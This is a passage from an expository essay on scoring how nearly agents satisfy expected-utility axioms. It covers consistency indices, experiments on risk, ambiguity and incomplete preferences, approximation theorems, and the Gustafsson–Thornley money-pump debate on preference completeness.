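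If the draw was fair, the investor made a particularly bad mistake, because she could have had the same chances of the same amounts for less money. Economists call such choices dominated. An agent can avoid dominated choices and still violate expected utility. For example, a man with $8 faces prices of $1 and $2, and buys 6 tokens in account 1 and 1 in account 2. Later he has $11, the prices are $1 and $3, and he buys 5 and 2. He satisfies GARP and always holds more tokens in the cheaper account, but he moved tokens into account 2 when it became more expensive. The two price ratios differ by a factor of 1.5, and we can split the correction between the two choices, so (1 + e)² = 1.5 and e is about 0.22. The correction is equivalent to treating the fair draw as 55% likely to pick account 1 on the first occasion and 45% likely on the second.

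Without the assumption of risk aversion, both of the man's purchases can maximise expected utility. Suppose his utility rises in two equal steps, at 2 tokens and at 6. With either $8 or $11, he could reach both targets in account 1 or one target in each account, but he couldn't afford to reach three.

Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou developed a method that allows for such functions. They treat the utilities of a finite set of token amounts as unknowns and write an inequality for each affordable alternative built from those amounts. One of them compares 2 and 4 tokens on Monday with the same amounts swapped. A computer can check whether any increasing utility function satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, the tester shrinks the budgets, as for the CCEI, until one does. The fraction of the budgets that remains is a version of the CCEI for expected utility. For our investor,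 it is at most 0.8 if the draw is fair, because the swapped amounts would have cost $8 out of $10 on Monday.

### Three large experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to three experiments that other researchers had run, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States. Each participant divided 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that both were equally likely to pay out. Only five of the 3,724 participants fitted expected utility exactly. The table gives the results for the rest. If CCEI and e ranked participants identically, their correlation would be −1, because a high CCEI and a low e both indicate consistency.

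| Experiment | Participants | Median e | Correlation between CCEI and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | 2.73 | −0.18 |
| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | 2.53 | −0.11 |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | 2.09 | −0.35 |

The correlations are weak. Among people with a CCEI of exactly 1, e varied as much as it did among all participants, and many of them had made at least one dominated choice. Even when it is perfect, the CCEI is therefore a poor measure of how close someone comes to maximising expected utility. People with a low e do generally have a high CCEI, as expected, since expected utility maximisers are also ordinal utility maximisers.

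An e of 2.53 means that at least one of the participant's choices made sense only if we suppose they treated a fair draw as about 78% likely to pick one of the accounts. That seems a large distortion, but e, like the CCEI, depends on the worst choice rather than the typical one. In the 2016 experiment, where everyone had the same budgets, 172 people had the same e of 3.59 because a single budget with very unequal prices determined it. Prices also limit how large e can be, so we should be wary of comparing medians across experiments that used different budgets. The main patterns stayed the same when Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's one or two worst choices.

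In all three experiments, people aged 16 to 34 came closer to expected utility than people over 65, and people in work came closer than people who weren't. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, or responded quickly in a task that requires ignoring a misleading cue, also came closer in all three. More educated people came significantly closer only in the Dutch experiment. Men came significantly closer than women only in the 2019 experiment, where households with incomes above $100,000 also came closer than those with incomes below $20,000.

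Echenique and colleagues also tested whether participants were expected utility maximisers who misperceived prices. Even under the assumptions least favourable to expected utility, they rejected this hypothesis for only 30% of participants in the Dutch sample and for 11% and 21% in the two American samples. Failing to reject it for the others is weak evidence that they maximise expected utility, because the rejection rate depends heavily on how much misperception the test allows.

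Using e and using the budget-shrinking index of Polisson, Quah and Renou can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. One participant in the 2016 experiment always held nearly equal amounts in both accounts, and scored 1 on the budget-shrinking index but had a large e. To see why, suppose the prices are $1 and $4 and someone buys 49.9 tokens in the cheap account and 50.1 in the expensive one. We have to distort the odds by a factor of four to explain this choice, so e is at least 3. Yet swapping the amounts would have saved only a quarter of one per cent of the budget. Most people would call this person very cautious and slightly careless, so the budget-shrinking index seems the better measure here.

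Other participants have a low e but score badly on the budget-shrinking index. The two measures treat risk aversion differently, but that doesn't explain their disagreements, which persist when the budget-shrinking index assumes risk aversion too. Echenique and colleagues concede that other models of error might explain the cautious participant's choices. They think it is better to permit only errors specified in advance, because a flexible enough model of error could reconcile any choices with expected utility. That is a good reason to choose the type of error before looking at the data, but it doesn't show that distorted odds are the right type. A tester who wants to know how much an agent's departures from expected utility cost it should prefer an index measured in money.

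### Known and unknown odds

Expected utility can also fail because people dislike not knowing the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, to an extent that no fixed beliefs can explain. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, measured how much this matters using data from an earlier experiment, in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three accounts. These people knew that account 2 had a one in three chance of paying out, but only that the chances for accounts 1 and 3 added up to two thirds. Dembo and colleagues compared them with 168 people who did the same task knowing that all three accounts were equally likely to pay out.

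They extended the CCEI to a series of increasingly strict standards by measuring how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit each one. The loosest standard allows any increasing utility function. A stricter one requires the person to avoid dominated choices, given the known odds, and to treat the two unknown accounts alike. It doesn't specify how likely each of those accounts is, so someone who dislikes unknown odds can still meet it. The next standard requires the person to avoid dominated choices when all three accounts have a probability of one third. The strictest requires the person to maximise expected utility with those probabilities. Each standard implies the looser ones, so a person's score can't rise as the standards get stricter.

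The table shows three of these scores for six participants whose habits were particularly clear.

| What the participant usually did | Any utility function | Unknown odds allowed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held nearly equal amounts in all three accounts | 0.994 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| Put everything in the cheapest account | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Spent the same on each account | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
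| Held nearly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.660 |
| Held similar amounts in the two unknown accounts | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.801 |
| Often held equal amounts in account 2 and one unknown account | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

The first three participants are close to expected utility, though one seems to avoid every risk and another to be indifferent to risk. The fourth has by far the lowest expected utility score, 0.660, but isn't choosing erratically. This person holds equal amounts in the two unknown accounts so that the unknown odds don't matter. A tester couldn't distinguish this policy from a string of mistakes by the score alone.

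Dembo and colleagues also tested a specific model of such behaviour, which values a purchase at

⅔α u(smaller unknown amount) + ⅓ u(x₂) + ⅔(1 − α) u(larger unknown amount).

When α is ½, this model is expected utility with equal odds. A higher α puts more weight on the worse of the two unknown accounts. With the best α for each person, the fourth participant's score rises from 0.660 to 0.852. In the whole group, 29% scored above 0.9 for expected utility, 40% for this model, and 68% for the standard that allows unknown odds. The best values of α were mostly just above ½, so the typical dislike of unknown odds was mild.

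Some of this improvement was inevitable, because a looser standard fits any data at least as well as a stricter one. To account for this, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but came as close as the real participants to avoiding dominated choices under equal odds. Allowing unknown odds raised the real participants' scores more than it raised the simulated scores. Assuming some other fixed odds for accounts 1 and 3 didn't improve the fit to expected utility, so the participants didn't simply believe that one of the two was likelier.

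Not knowing the odds didn't make people less consistent overall. The distributions of scores were statistically indistinguishable between the two experiments, both for any utility function (p = 0.43) and for expected utility (p = 0.23). But the reasons for falling short differed. When people knew the odds, their scores fell short of 1 under the no-dominated-choices standard, and moving to expected utility lowered them further by only about a fifth of that shortfall. Most of the departure from expected utility therefore came from inconsistent or dominated purchases rather than from failures of independence. When the odds were unknown, the part of the shortfall that a dislike of unknown odds might explain was larger than the rest for 80 of the 154 people and smaller for the other 74.

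This suggests that over a broad range of choices, people may lose less by violating independence than one would expect from how often they violate it in tests like Kahneman and Tversky's. Kahneman and Tversky designed their common-ratio choices to provoke violations, whereas a computer picked the budgets here at random. The result doesn't mean that people satisfy independence when they know the odds.

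### When nearly satisfying the axioms is enough

The indices describe a finite set of choices, and don't establish that an agent that nearly satisfies an axiom is close to an expected utility maximiser on choices it hasn't made. Chambers and Echenique prove a result linking near-compliance with this kind of closeness, which is the strongest support so far for treating compliance as a matter of degree.

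They start with an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. Of all lotteries, the agent's favourite is getting one particular outcome for certain, and its least favourite is getting another for certain. Between two lotteries that can give only these two outcomes, it always prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. For any lottery A, let u(A) be the chance of the best outcome at which the agent finds such a lottery exactly as good as A. In the holiday example, Bangkok had a utility of 0.75 because the agent found it as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff, the best outcome, and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, the worst.

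If the agent satisfied independence exactly, it would be indifferent between the mixture pA + (1 − p)B and a pu(A) + (1 − p)u(B) chance of the best outcome. Chambers and Echenique allow the chance that the agent finds as good as the mixture to differ from this value by less than ε, for every pair of lotteries and every mixture. They call this condition approximate reduction of compound lotteries, but it takes the place of independence in the exact theorem because they write each mixture as a single lottery with the final probabilities. A tester can measure the discrepancies with the same sweep of probabilities as in the continuity test.

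Now let ℓ be the expected utility function that agrees with u on every certain outcome. The theorem states that if there are n possible outcomes, then for every lottery A,

|u(A) − ℓ(A)| < (n − 1)ε.

The proof builds each lottery one outcome at a time. A lottery over two outcomes is a single mixture of certainties, so the error, meaning the difference between u and ℓ, is less than ε. A lottery over three outcomes mixes one certainty with a lottery over the other two. This adds at most ε to the two-outcome error, so the total is below 2ε. Each further outcome adds at most another ε. A lottery that can yield only two of the n outcomes therefore has an error below ε, however large n is.

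With ε = 0.02, the agent's u lies within 0.04 of an expected utility function if there are three outcomes, and within 0.18 if there are ten. The lottery with a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 30% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.675, so the agent must value it between 0.635 and 0.715. It will therefore prefer Bangkok for certain, which has a utility of 0.75. If we shift 5 percentage points from Amsterdam to Cardiff, the expected utility rises to 0.725 and the range becomes 0.685 to 0.765. The agent may now prefer the lottery to Bangkok, although an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would not.

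We can also work out what it would cost the agent to follow ℓ instead of its own preferences. Let δ be the largest gap between u and ℓ. Suppose B is the agent's favourite among the lotteries on offer, and A is the one with the highest ℓ. Then

u(B) − u(A) = [u(B) − ℓ(B)] + [ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)] + [ℓ(A) − u(A)].

The terms in the first and last brackets are at most δ each, and the middle one is zero or negative because A has the highest ℓ. The loss is therefore at most 2δ, which is less than 0.08 with three outcomes and less than 0.36 with ten. An adviser who replaced the agent's preferences with the nearby expected utility function would never do more harm, by the agent's own standards, than lowering its chance of the best outcome by 8 or 36 percentage points respectively. This guarantee is useful with three outcomes, but with ten it permits very serious mistakes.

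Conversely, if u and ℓ agree on outcomes that are certain and always differ by less than ε, then the agent satisfies the relaxed condition with 4ε in place of ε. For example, an agent within 0.02 of expected utility must have a discrepancy below 0.08. So an agent that nearly satisfies the condition is close to expected utility, and vice versa, but applying the two results in turn loosens the bound. With three outcomes, an agent that satisfies the condition with ε = 0.02 is within 0.04 of expected utility, but from that 0.04 the converse guarantees only that the agent satisfies the condition with 0.16.

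Relaxing independence directly gives a weaker result. Suppose that whenever the agent is indifferent between A and B, we can keep it indifferent after mixing each with C by adjusting one of the mixing probabilities by less than ε. Chambers and Echenique then prove only that the gap is below n²ε. With ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.18 for three outcomes and 2 for ten, which is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1.

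### How small the violations have to be

In Chambers and Echenique's common-ratio example, shifting one mixing probability by 0.02 was enough to remove the reversal. However, an agent who fits their model, cumulative prospect theory, has an ε considerably larger than 0.02. If winning 4,000 is the best outcome and winning nothing is the worst, the model's formulas give 3,000 for certain a u of about 0.94. An even chance of 3,000 should then be as good as a 47% chance of 4,000, but under the model it is only as good as a 40% chance. The discrepancy is nearly 0.07, more than three times the shift that removes the reversal, so the theorem can't be used to show that this agent is closer than about 0.13 to expected utility. To apply the theorem, a tester has to look for the largest discrepancy over all mixtures, and any finite set of questions gives only a lower bound on ε.

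The theorem also requires the agent to satisfy the remaining axioms exactly. If its preferences contain even one cycle, or it can't compare some pair of lotteries, no function u represents its preferences, so there is no distance from ℓ to measure. The result therefore supports treating departures from independence as a matter of degree, but it doesn't cover an agent that slightly violates both independence and transitivity. Most of the people in the experiments fit that description, and very few of those in *Ever since Ellsberg* satisfied even GARP perfectly.

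The distance between u and ℓ also depends on which u we choose to represent the agent's preferences. The cube of u represents the same preferences, because cubing preserves order. But for an agent that maximises expected utility exactly, the cube of u differs from ℓ by up to 0.38. Chambers and Echenique avoid this arbitrariness by fixing the scale at both ends and, in the proof, defining u as a chance of the best outcome. Two testers must therefore use the same scale to compare agents.

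Even on the prescribed scale, the importance of a gap depends on the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are gaining $10, staying as you are, and dying. Almost everyone would put the first two extremely close together near 1, and death at 0. An error of 0.04 is then far larger than the difference between gaining $10 and gaining nothing, and a loss of 0.08 is as bad as exchanging a certain $10 for an 8% chance of death and a 92% chance of $10. If losing $10 replaced death as the worst outcome, mistakes of the same size would be trivial.

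When the odds are unknown, the size of the stakes can matter as well. Chambers and Echenique prove a similar theorem for that case, measuring payoffs in money or in units of utility. If the violations of independence never exceed some fixed amount, the agent's valuations stay within twice that amount of an expected utility function. But suppose an agent thinks that account 1 has somewhere between a 25% and a 75% chance of paying out, and judges every purchase by its worst case. Ten units in either account alone are worth 2.5 to it, while five in each are worth 5. Under independence, five in each would also be worth 2.5, so the violation is 2.5. Multiply the payoffs by ten and the violation becomes 25. No fixed limit covers every purchase, so the theorem doesn't show that such an agent is near any expected utility maximiser, however small its violations are when little is at stake.

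## Scoring an agent whose preferences are incomplete

An agent that can't compare some lotteries falls outside Chambers and Echenique's theorem, but it can still fully satisfy transitivity and independence. A tester has to find the pairs the agent can't compare, distinguish these gaps from indifference and from mistakes, and decide whether they should lower the score.

### The small-improvement test

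Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference. In both cases the agent has no strict preference between A and B, and if forced to choose, it may take A one time and B the next.

To tell incomparability from indifference, the tester replaces A with A+, a slightly improved version that the agent strictly prefers to A. If the agent was indifferent between A and B and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer A+ to B. If it still has no preference, A and B were incomparable. Jane's two careers were incomparable because she still didn't prefer singing to being an astronaut when singing came with a $100 bonus. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example of each case. Someone indifferent between two pots that each hold ten $1 bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after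 a dollar is added to the egg.

Thornley also describes how to run the test using only choices. The agent picks A over B, and the tester then offers to swap A for B. If the agent accepts, it has no strict preference either way, assuming its preferences haven't changed. The tester now offers to swap B for A plus a dollar. An indifferent agent that likes money will accept, so a refusal indicates a gap in its preferences. An agent that can't compare the options might also accept, so the tester should repeat the offer several times.

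The test can mistake a coarse sense of taste for incomparability, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. Suppose she notices a difference only if it exceeds 1 on some scale, and that A, B and A+ are at 0, 0.6 and 1.1. She prefers A+ to A but can't tell B from either, so A and B look incomparable. To avoid this mistake, we can improve A+ again, to an A++ that she prefers to A+. A and A++ are then more than 2 apart, so B can't be within 1 of both. If an agent still can't rank B against either A or A++, a fixed threshold of perception doesn't explain why.

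### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that it might be more realistic to allow cases in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally desirable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel utility theory that allows such cases. One of his theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964) published a correction showing that it holds under stronger conditions, for example when finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

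The modern version of the result comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They keep the other standard axioms and prove that a whole set U of utility functions represents the agent:

A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in U.

If every function in U ranks A at least as high as B, so does the agent. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the agent can't compare A and B. When U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

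Suppose Jane judges careers by two utility functions: u₁, which reflects her wish for an audience, and u₂, which reflects her wish for adventure. The bonus raises both by one unit.

| | Singer (A) | Singer with bonus (A+) | Astronaut (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| u₂ | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so Jane prefers A+ to A. But u₁ ranks both versions of singing above being an astronaut, and u₂ ranks both below it, so two of the three pairs are incomparable.

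Jane still satisfies transitivity and independence. If every function in a set ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every function also ranks X above Z. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one each function ranks higher, so the functions agree after the mixing exactly when they agreed before it.

Continuity is harder to score, because the version of the axiom used so far requires a point of exact indifference, and an agent with incomplete preferences may not have one. For example, suppose a traveller has two utility functions, both of which give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, but one gives Bangkok 0.75 and the other gives it 0.5. The traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is below 50%, and prefers the lottery when it is above 75%. Between those figures the two are incomparable, and the traveller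 is never indifferent. The theorem for incomplete preferences therefore uses a different form of continuity, which requires roughly that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds for the lottery they approach. A tester who used the original form would penalise the same gap under both completeness and continuity.

A single utility function can agree with every strict preference such an agent has. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that we can choose the set of utility functions so that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, every function in the set gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility. In Jane's case, u₁, u₂ and any average of them all fit her strict preferences, though they disagree about whether she should go into space. A tester who looks for one function that fits those preferences will find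 many, and would have no reason to suspect that her preferences are incomplete.

### How coin flips produce cycles

If the tester forces Jane to choose, her record may look intransitive even though none of her preferences conflict. Suppose she always takes A+ over A and flips a fair coin for each of the other two pairs. One time in four, she will take A over B and B over A+, which forms a cycle with her preference for A+ over A.

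Comparing cycles with reversals, which helps to identify random mistakes, would make matters worse here. If an agent with a fixed ranking errs independently and equally often on every pair, its rate of cycles is half its rate of reversals. Jane never reverses her answer about A and A+, and reverses the other two half the time, so her average reversal rate is one third. The tester would expect cycles in a sixth of the rounds, find them in a quarter, and conclude that some of Jane's intransitivity is real.

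By repeating the questions, the tester can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, even without letting Jane decline to choose. Over many rounds, she always takes A+ over A, but splits evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. An indifferent person would also split evenly between A and B, but would nearly always take A+ over B. A tester who has to force choices, as tests of language models often do, should therefore include a slightly improved version of one option in each set. If Jane picked one of her two utility functions at random and used it for a whole round, her choice frequencies would be the same, but her choices within a round would never form a cycle, because each function ranks all three options.

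### Experiments that let people decline or delegate

Cettolin and Riedl ran what amounts to a small-improvement test with 21 steps. Their 2015 working paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, describes it most fully. Students in Maastricht chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if the draw produced their colour. Urn A had a known mix, which changed by five balls from one step to the next. Urn B had an unknown mix, which stayed the same. Students could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

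Someone who is truly indifferent can tick this option only once, because if a 40% chance of winning is exactly as good as urn B, a 45% chance must be better. But someone who can only narrow urn B's chance down to between 33% and 47% may be unable to compare it with known chances of 35%, 40% and 45%, and so may tick the option three times.

Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 23% never ticked the option, 29% ticked it once and 48% ticked it at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl left out another 20 people who made plainly bad choices in the first or last row, but including them gave similar results. To test whether people were just failing to notice small differences, they replaced urn B with a certain €7.50 for a new group. In that group, 90% ticked the option at most once, so a general insensitivity to small differences is an unlikely explanation for the repeated ticking. When they raised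 the prize for urn B to €20 for a third group, repeated ticking remained common and moved towards higher known chances of winning, as it should if people were unsure how urn B compared with urn A.

Some people may delegate a choice to a coin flip because they like randomising, rather than because their preferences are incomplete. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the study, includes a further experiment to separate the two motives. Roughly half of all participants again behaved in a way that standard models with complete preferences couldn't explain. Of these, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a preference for randomising, and the rest fitted both. The choices of about a quarter of all participants therefore point specifically to incompleteness. *Difficult Decisions*, which used a different payment scheme,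 also found that behaviour indicating incomplete preferences was associated with deliberate randomising.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online directly how they ranked pairs of gambles. The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb. One gamble, for instance, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences from these rankings and use them to choose between two other gambles for them at the end. The algorithm ignored any pair that a participant couldn't rank, so participants had no reason to invent a preference.

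In this experiment, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but this answer made up only about 3% of all responses. The people who gave it did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between a gap in their preferences and a tie. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to report ties when the gambles had similar payoffs and gaps when the payoffs were very different.

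The proportion of gaps depends heavily on the questions, and harder questions produced many more. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people some gambles with hidden payoffs and others written as needlessly complicated sums. About half of the answers to the complicated questions were "don't know", and 76% of people gave that answer at least once.

Not knowing the odds explained few of the gaps in people's preferences. In a theory by the economist Truman Bewley, an agent with a single utility function can still have gaps in its preferences if it can't settle on one set of probabilities. But 36% of the people who were certain of the chance of a verb reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the odds, 37% still reported one. This suggests that most of the gaps came from people's tastes, for example because they didn't know how much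 risk they were willing to take.

Each participant also answered the same questions without the options to report a tie or a gap. These forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% when people had all four answers and only strict preferences counted. Including violations that involved ties raised the 1.7% to 3.3%. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 29% of the forced violations involved a pair that the person had called a tie or a gap. But so did 22% of the transitive comparisons, so ties and gaps probably caused only a small part of the intransitivity.

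Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many more people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of. In 14% of the cases where people had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when forced to choose, and nearly everyone did this at least once. Gambles that produced more reversals were also ones that other people more often said they couldn't rank (correlations of 0.80 and 0.83). If every reversal indicates a gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. This figure is hard to accept, because difficult questions would produce more mistakes as well as more gaps, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't rule out preferences that vary at random.

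Estimates from other methods vary just as widely. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of people were undecided in one early experiment that included an "I do not know" option, while 87% reported being unsure in another. In an experiment with headsets, 35% paid a small cost to put off a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that most people who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating. When they chose, their choices were largely consistent, and for most of them a model with transitive but incomplete preferences worked better than ordinary maximisation.

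### A money pump for gaps

Aumann thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms. People violate others too, but he found this one "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Cettolin and Riedl). The main argument against his view is a money pump. Suppose Jane has A+, the singing job with a bonus, and someone offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers to swap B for A, the singing job without the bonus. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again, which would leave her with a job she considers strictly worse than the one she started with.

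The traveller with cyclic preferences paid for each new ticket because he strictly preferred it to the one he held, but Jane's preferences don't make her accept either trade. She could refuse one and lose nothing, so this pump shows at most that incomplete preferences permit a loss.

In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to rule out this escape. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Once Jane holds B, she can no longer get A+, and she has no preference between B and A, so it can't be irrational for her to take A. Yet the two trades together are irrational, because they leave her worse off than if she had refused both. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, which here must be the first trade.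 So Jane is rationally required to keep A+ whenever giving it up would leave her with a choice between B and A. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build another pump, in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to accept every step. He concludes that such preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences are complete in his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. If rationality doesn't require completeness, he needs new arguments for the other three axioms.

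### Never taking less than you turned down

Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, Jane refuses to swap B for A, because A is worse than the A+ she gave up. She ends up with B, which isn't worse than A+. Thornley claims that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness.

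He also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose that after giving up A+, an agent has to choose between A and some option C. The policy rules out A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it strictly preferred A to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A+ to C. Both of the options that remained would be worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A+. (Without foresight, an agent could end up in exactly this position, and the policy would forbid both options.)

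Gustafsson objects that the policy gives the agent no reason to refuse A once A+ is gone, because A is no worse than B. He had already criticised the policy in his book as a version of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when nothing in the remaining options supports it. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences.

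Thornley is willing to grant that the agent may have no reason to refuse A. He is asking whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences, not what rationality requires, so it is enough for him that some of them might follow the policy. This seems a good reply to people who infer completeness from the claim that advanced agents will avoid sure losses. It doesn't refute Gustafsson's argument about rationality, which depends on whether decision-tree separability holds.

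Another objection is that the policy gradually makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. Once Jane has turned down A+ for B, she will always take B over A, as if she preferred B. Thornley accepts that this can happen, but only after an agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

Under this policy, the order of the questions affects whether a tester finds a cycle. Suppose Jane follows the policy throughout a forced-choice test, and flips a coin between B and either A or A+ when the policy allows both. If she first turns down A+ for B, the policy stops her from later taking A over B, so no cycle appears. But if the test begins with A and B, she may take A, and later take B over A+. The policy allows both choices, but they form a cycle with her preference for A+ over A. If the questions come in random order, her chance of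 producing a cycle is one in eight, compared with one in four without the policy. The policy protects her against losses, but a tester who counts cycles would still penalise her for any she produces. The tester should therefore say whether earlier questions count as real offers, and vary the order.

### A committee with vetoes

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each maximising its own utility function. The agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. In Jane's case, one member maximises u₁ and the other u₂. When she holds A+ and someone offers B, the first member vetoes the trade, so the pump can't start.

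But as Thornley points out, vetoes can also cost the committee something. Suppose Jane holds A and can swap it for B, and only then swap B for A+. Both members would like to end up with A+. The first member vetoes the swap for B, however, and Jane keeps A when she could have had A+. It would be no help for the first member to give way, because once Jane held B, the second member would veto the swap for A+, which would reduce its utility from 8 to 3. The committee can get A+ only if the second member can bind itself in advance. (Thornley's policy avoids this loss as long as refusing a trade counts as turning down everything it could have led to.)

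If the members can make binding agreements, though, they have a reason to give up their vetoes altogether. Suppose Jane expects one of two offers, each with probability 0.5. One would swap A for B, so that the first member loses three units of utility and the second gains six. Under the other, the first member would gain six units and the second would lose three. With vetoes, the committee refuses both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. A committee that made every worthwhile agreement of this kind would maximise a weighted sum of the two utility functions, and its preferences would be complete.

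This is a better argument for completeness than the simple money pump, because it shows that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off according to all its utility functions. But it applies only if the agent can foresee the offers, make the bargain before it knows which offer it will get, and keep the bargain afterwards. An agent that meets these conditions only sometimes would have a reason to close some gaps and leave others open.

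### Three ways to score a gap

Suppose three agents are each offered all ten pairs from a set of five lotteries and may decline to choose. Carol chooses from every pair, but one of her choices conflicts with the ranking that explains the other nine. Dan declines the three pairs from three of the lotteries, and his other seven choices fit a single ranking. Eve chooses from one pair and declines the rest. The table scores each agent by the largest share of choices that fit a single ranking, first counting each declined pair as a violation and then excluding declined pairs.

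| Agent | Pairs compared | Score with gaps as violations | Score with gaps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Dan | 7 of 10 | 70% | 100% |
| Eve | 1 of 10 | 10% | 100% |

Counting gaps as violations fits the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since an agent with even one gap isn't an expected utility maximiser. But it treats declining to choose as just as bad as contradicting oneself, and puts Dan well below Carol although only Carol has contradicted herself. It also gives agents an incentive to guess. If Dan flipped a coin for each of the three pairs he can't compare, he would have a three in four chance of avoiding a cycle, which would raise his score from 70% to 100%.

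Leaving gaps out has the opposite fault, because an agent can avoid contradicting itself by hardly ever answering. Eve's one answer couldn't have conflicted with anything, so her 100% isn't evidence that she is consistent. The test becomes easier even for Dan, who answered seven of the ten questions. Of the 128 possible sets of answers to those seven, 54 contain no cycle, so an agent that flipped coins would pass 42% of the time, compared with 12% if it answered all ten.

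The tester can correct for this by treating a gap as an answer that has to be consistent with the others. If Dan prefers X to Y and Y to Z, transitivity requires him to prefer X to Z, so declining to compare X and Z is a violation. Each of the two lotteries outside his group of three must therefore be better than all three or worse than all three. Only six of the 128 sets of answers (less than 5%) satisfy transitivity under this rule. By this standard Dan has passed a harder test than a consistent agent that answered all ten questions, and his gaps look much more like real incomparability than carelessness. Eve's single answer still passes automatically.

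*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) applies a similar idea to choices without risk. Participants could choose several options from a menu, and the study measured how well each person's choices fit three models of stable preferences that may include indifference, incompleteness or both. One of these models explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well.

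It seems best to report the share of comparable pairs separately from a consistency score that accepts a lack of preference as an answer. Dan would score 70% for comparability and 100% for consistency. Readers who accept Gustafsson's argument can count the missing 30% against him, while those who agree with Thornley can ignore it. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's choices needs both numbers. A utility function fitted to Jane's definite preferences might be u₁, which predicts that she will take A+ over B, or u₁ + u₂, which gives A+ a total of 10 and B a total of 11 and predicts the reverse. If she flips a coin, either prediction is right only half the time, even though her consistency score is perfect.

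A tester can raise the share of comparable pairs by asking easier questions. For lotteries, a better measure of a gap's size is the range of probabilities over which the agent can't compare an option with a mixture of a better and a worse one. The tester finds this range with the same sweep of probabilities as in the continuity test. For the traveller with two utilities for Bangkok, it is 25 percentage points wide. The number of questions affects only how precisely the tester can locate the ends of the range. Its width does depend on which better and worse options the tester uses, so comparing agents' gaps requires giving them the same ones.

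## Scoring an agent whose preferences change with context

An agent may rank every pair of options without a gap or a cycle, then reverse its answers when the tester rewords the questions. The axioms don't cover this case because they describe a single preference relation, in which A ≽ B either holds or doesn't. To test them, we must assume that an agent's choices reveal the same relation in every context. Context here means anything about a choice other than the outcomes and probabilities on offer, such as the menu, the wording, the assigned role or the agent's state.

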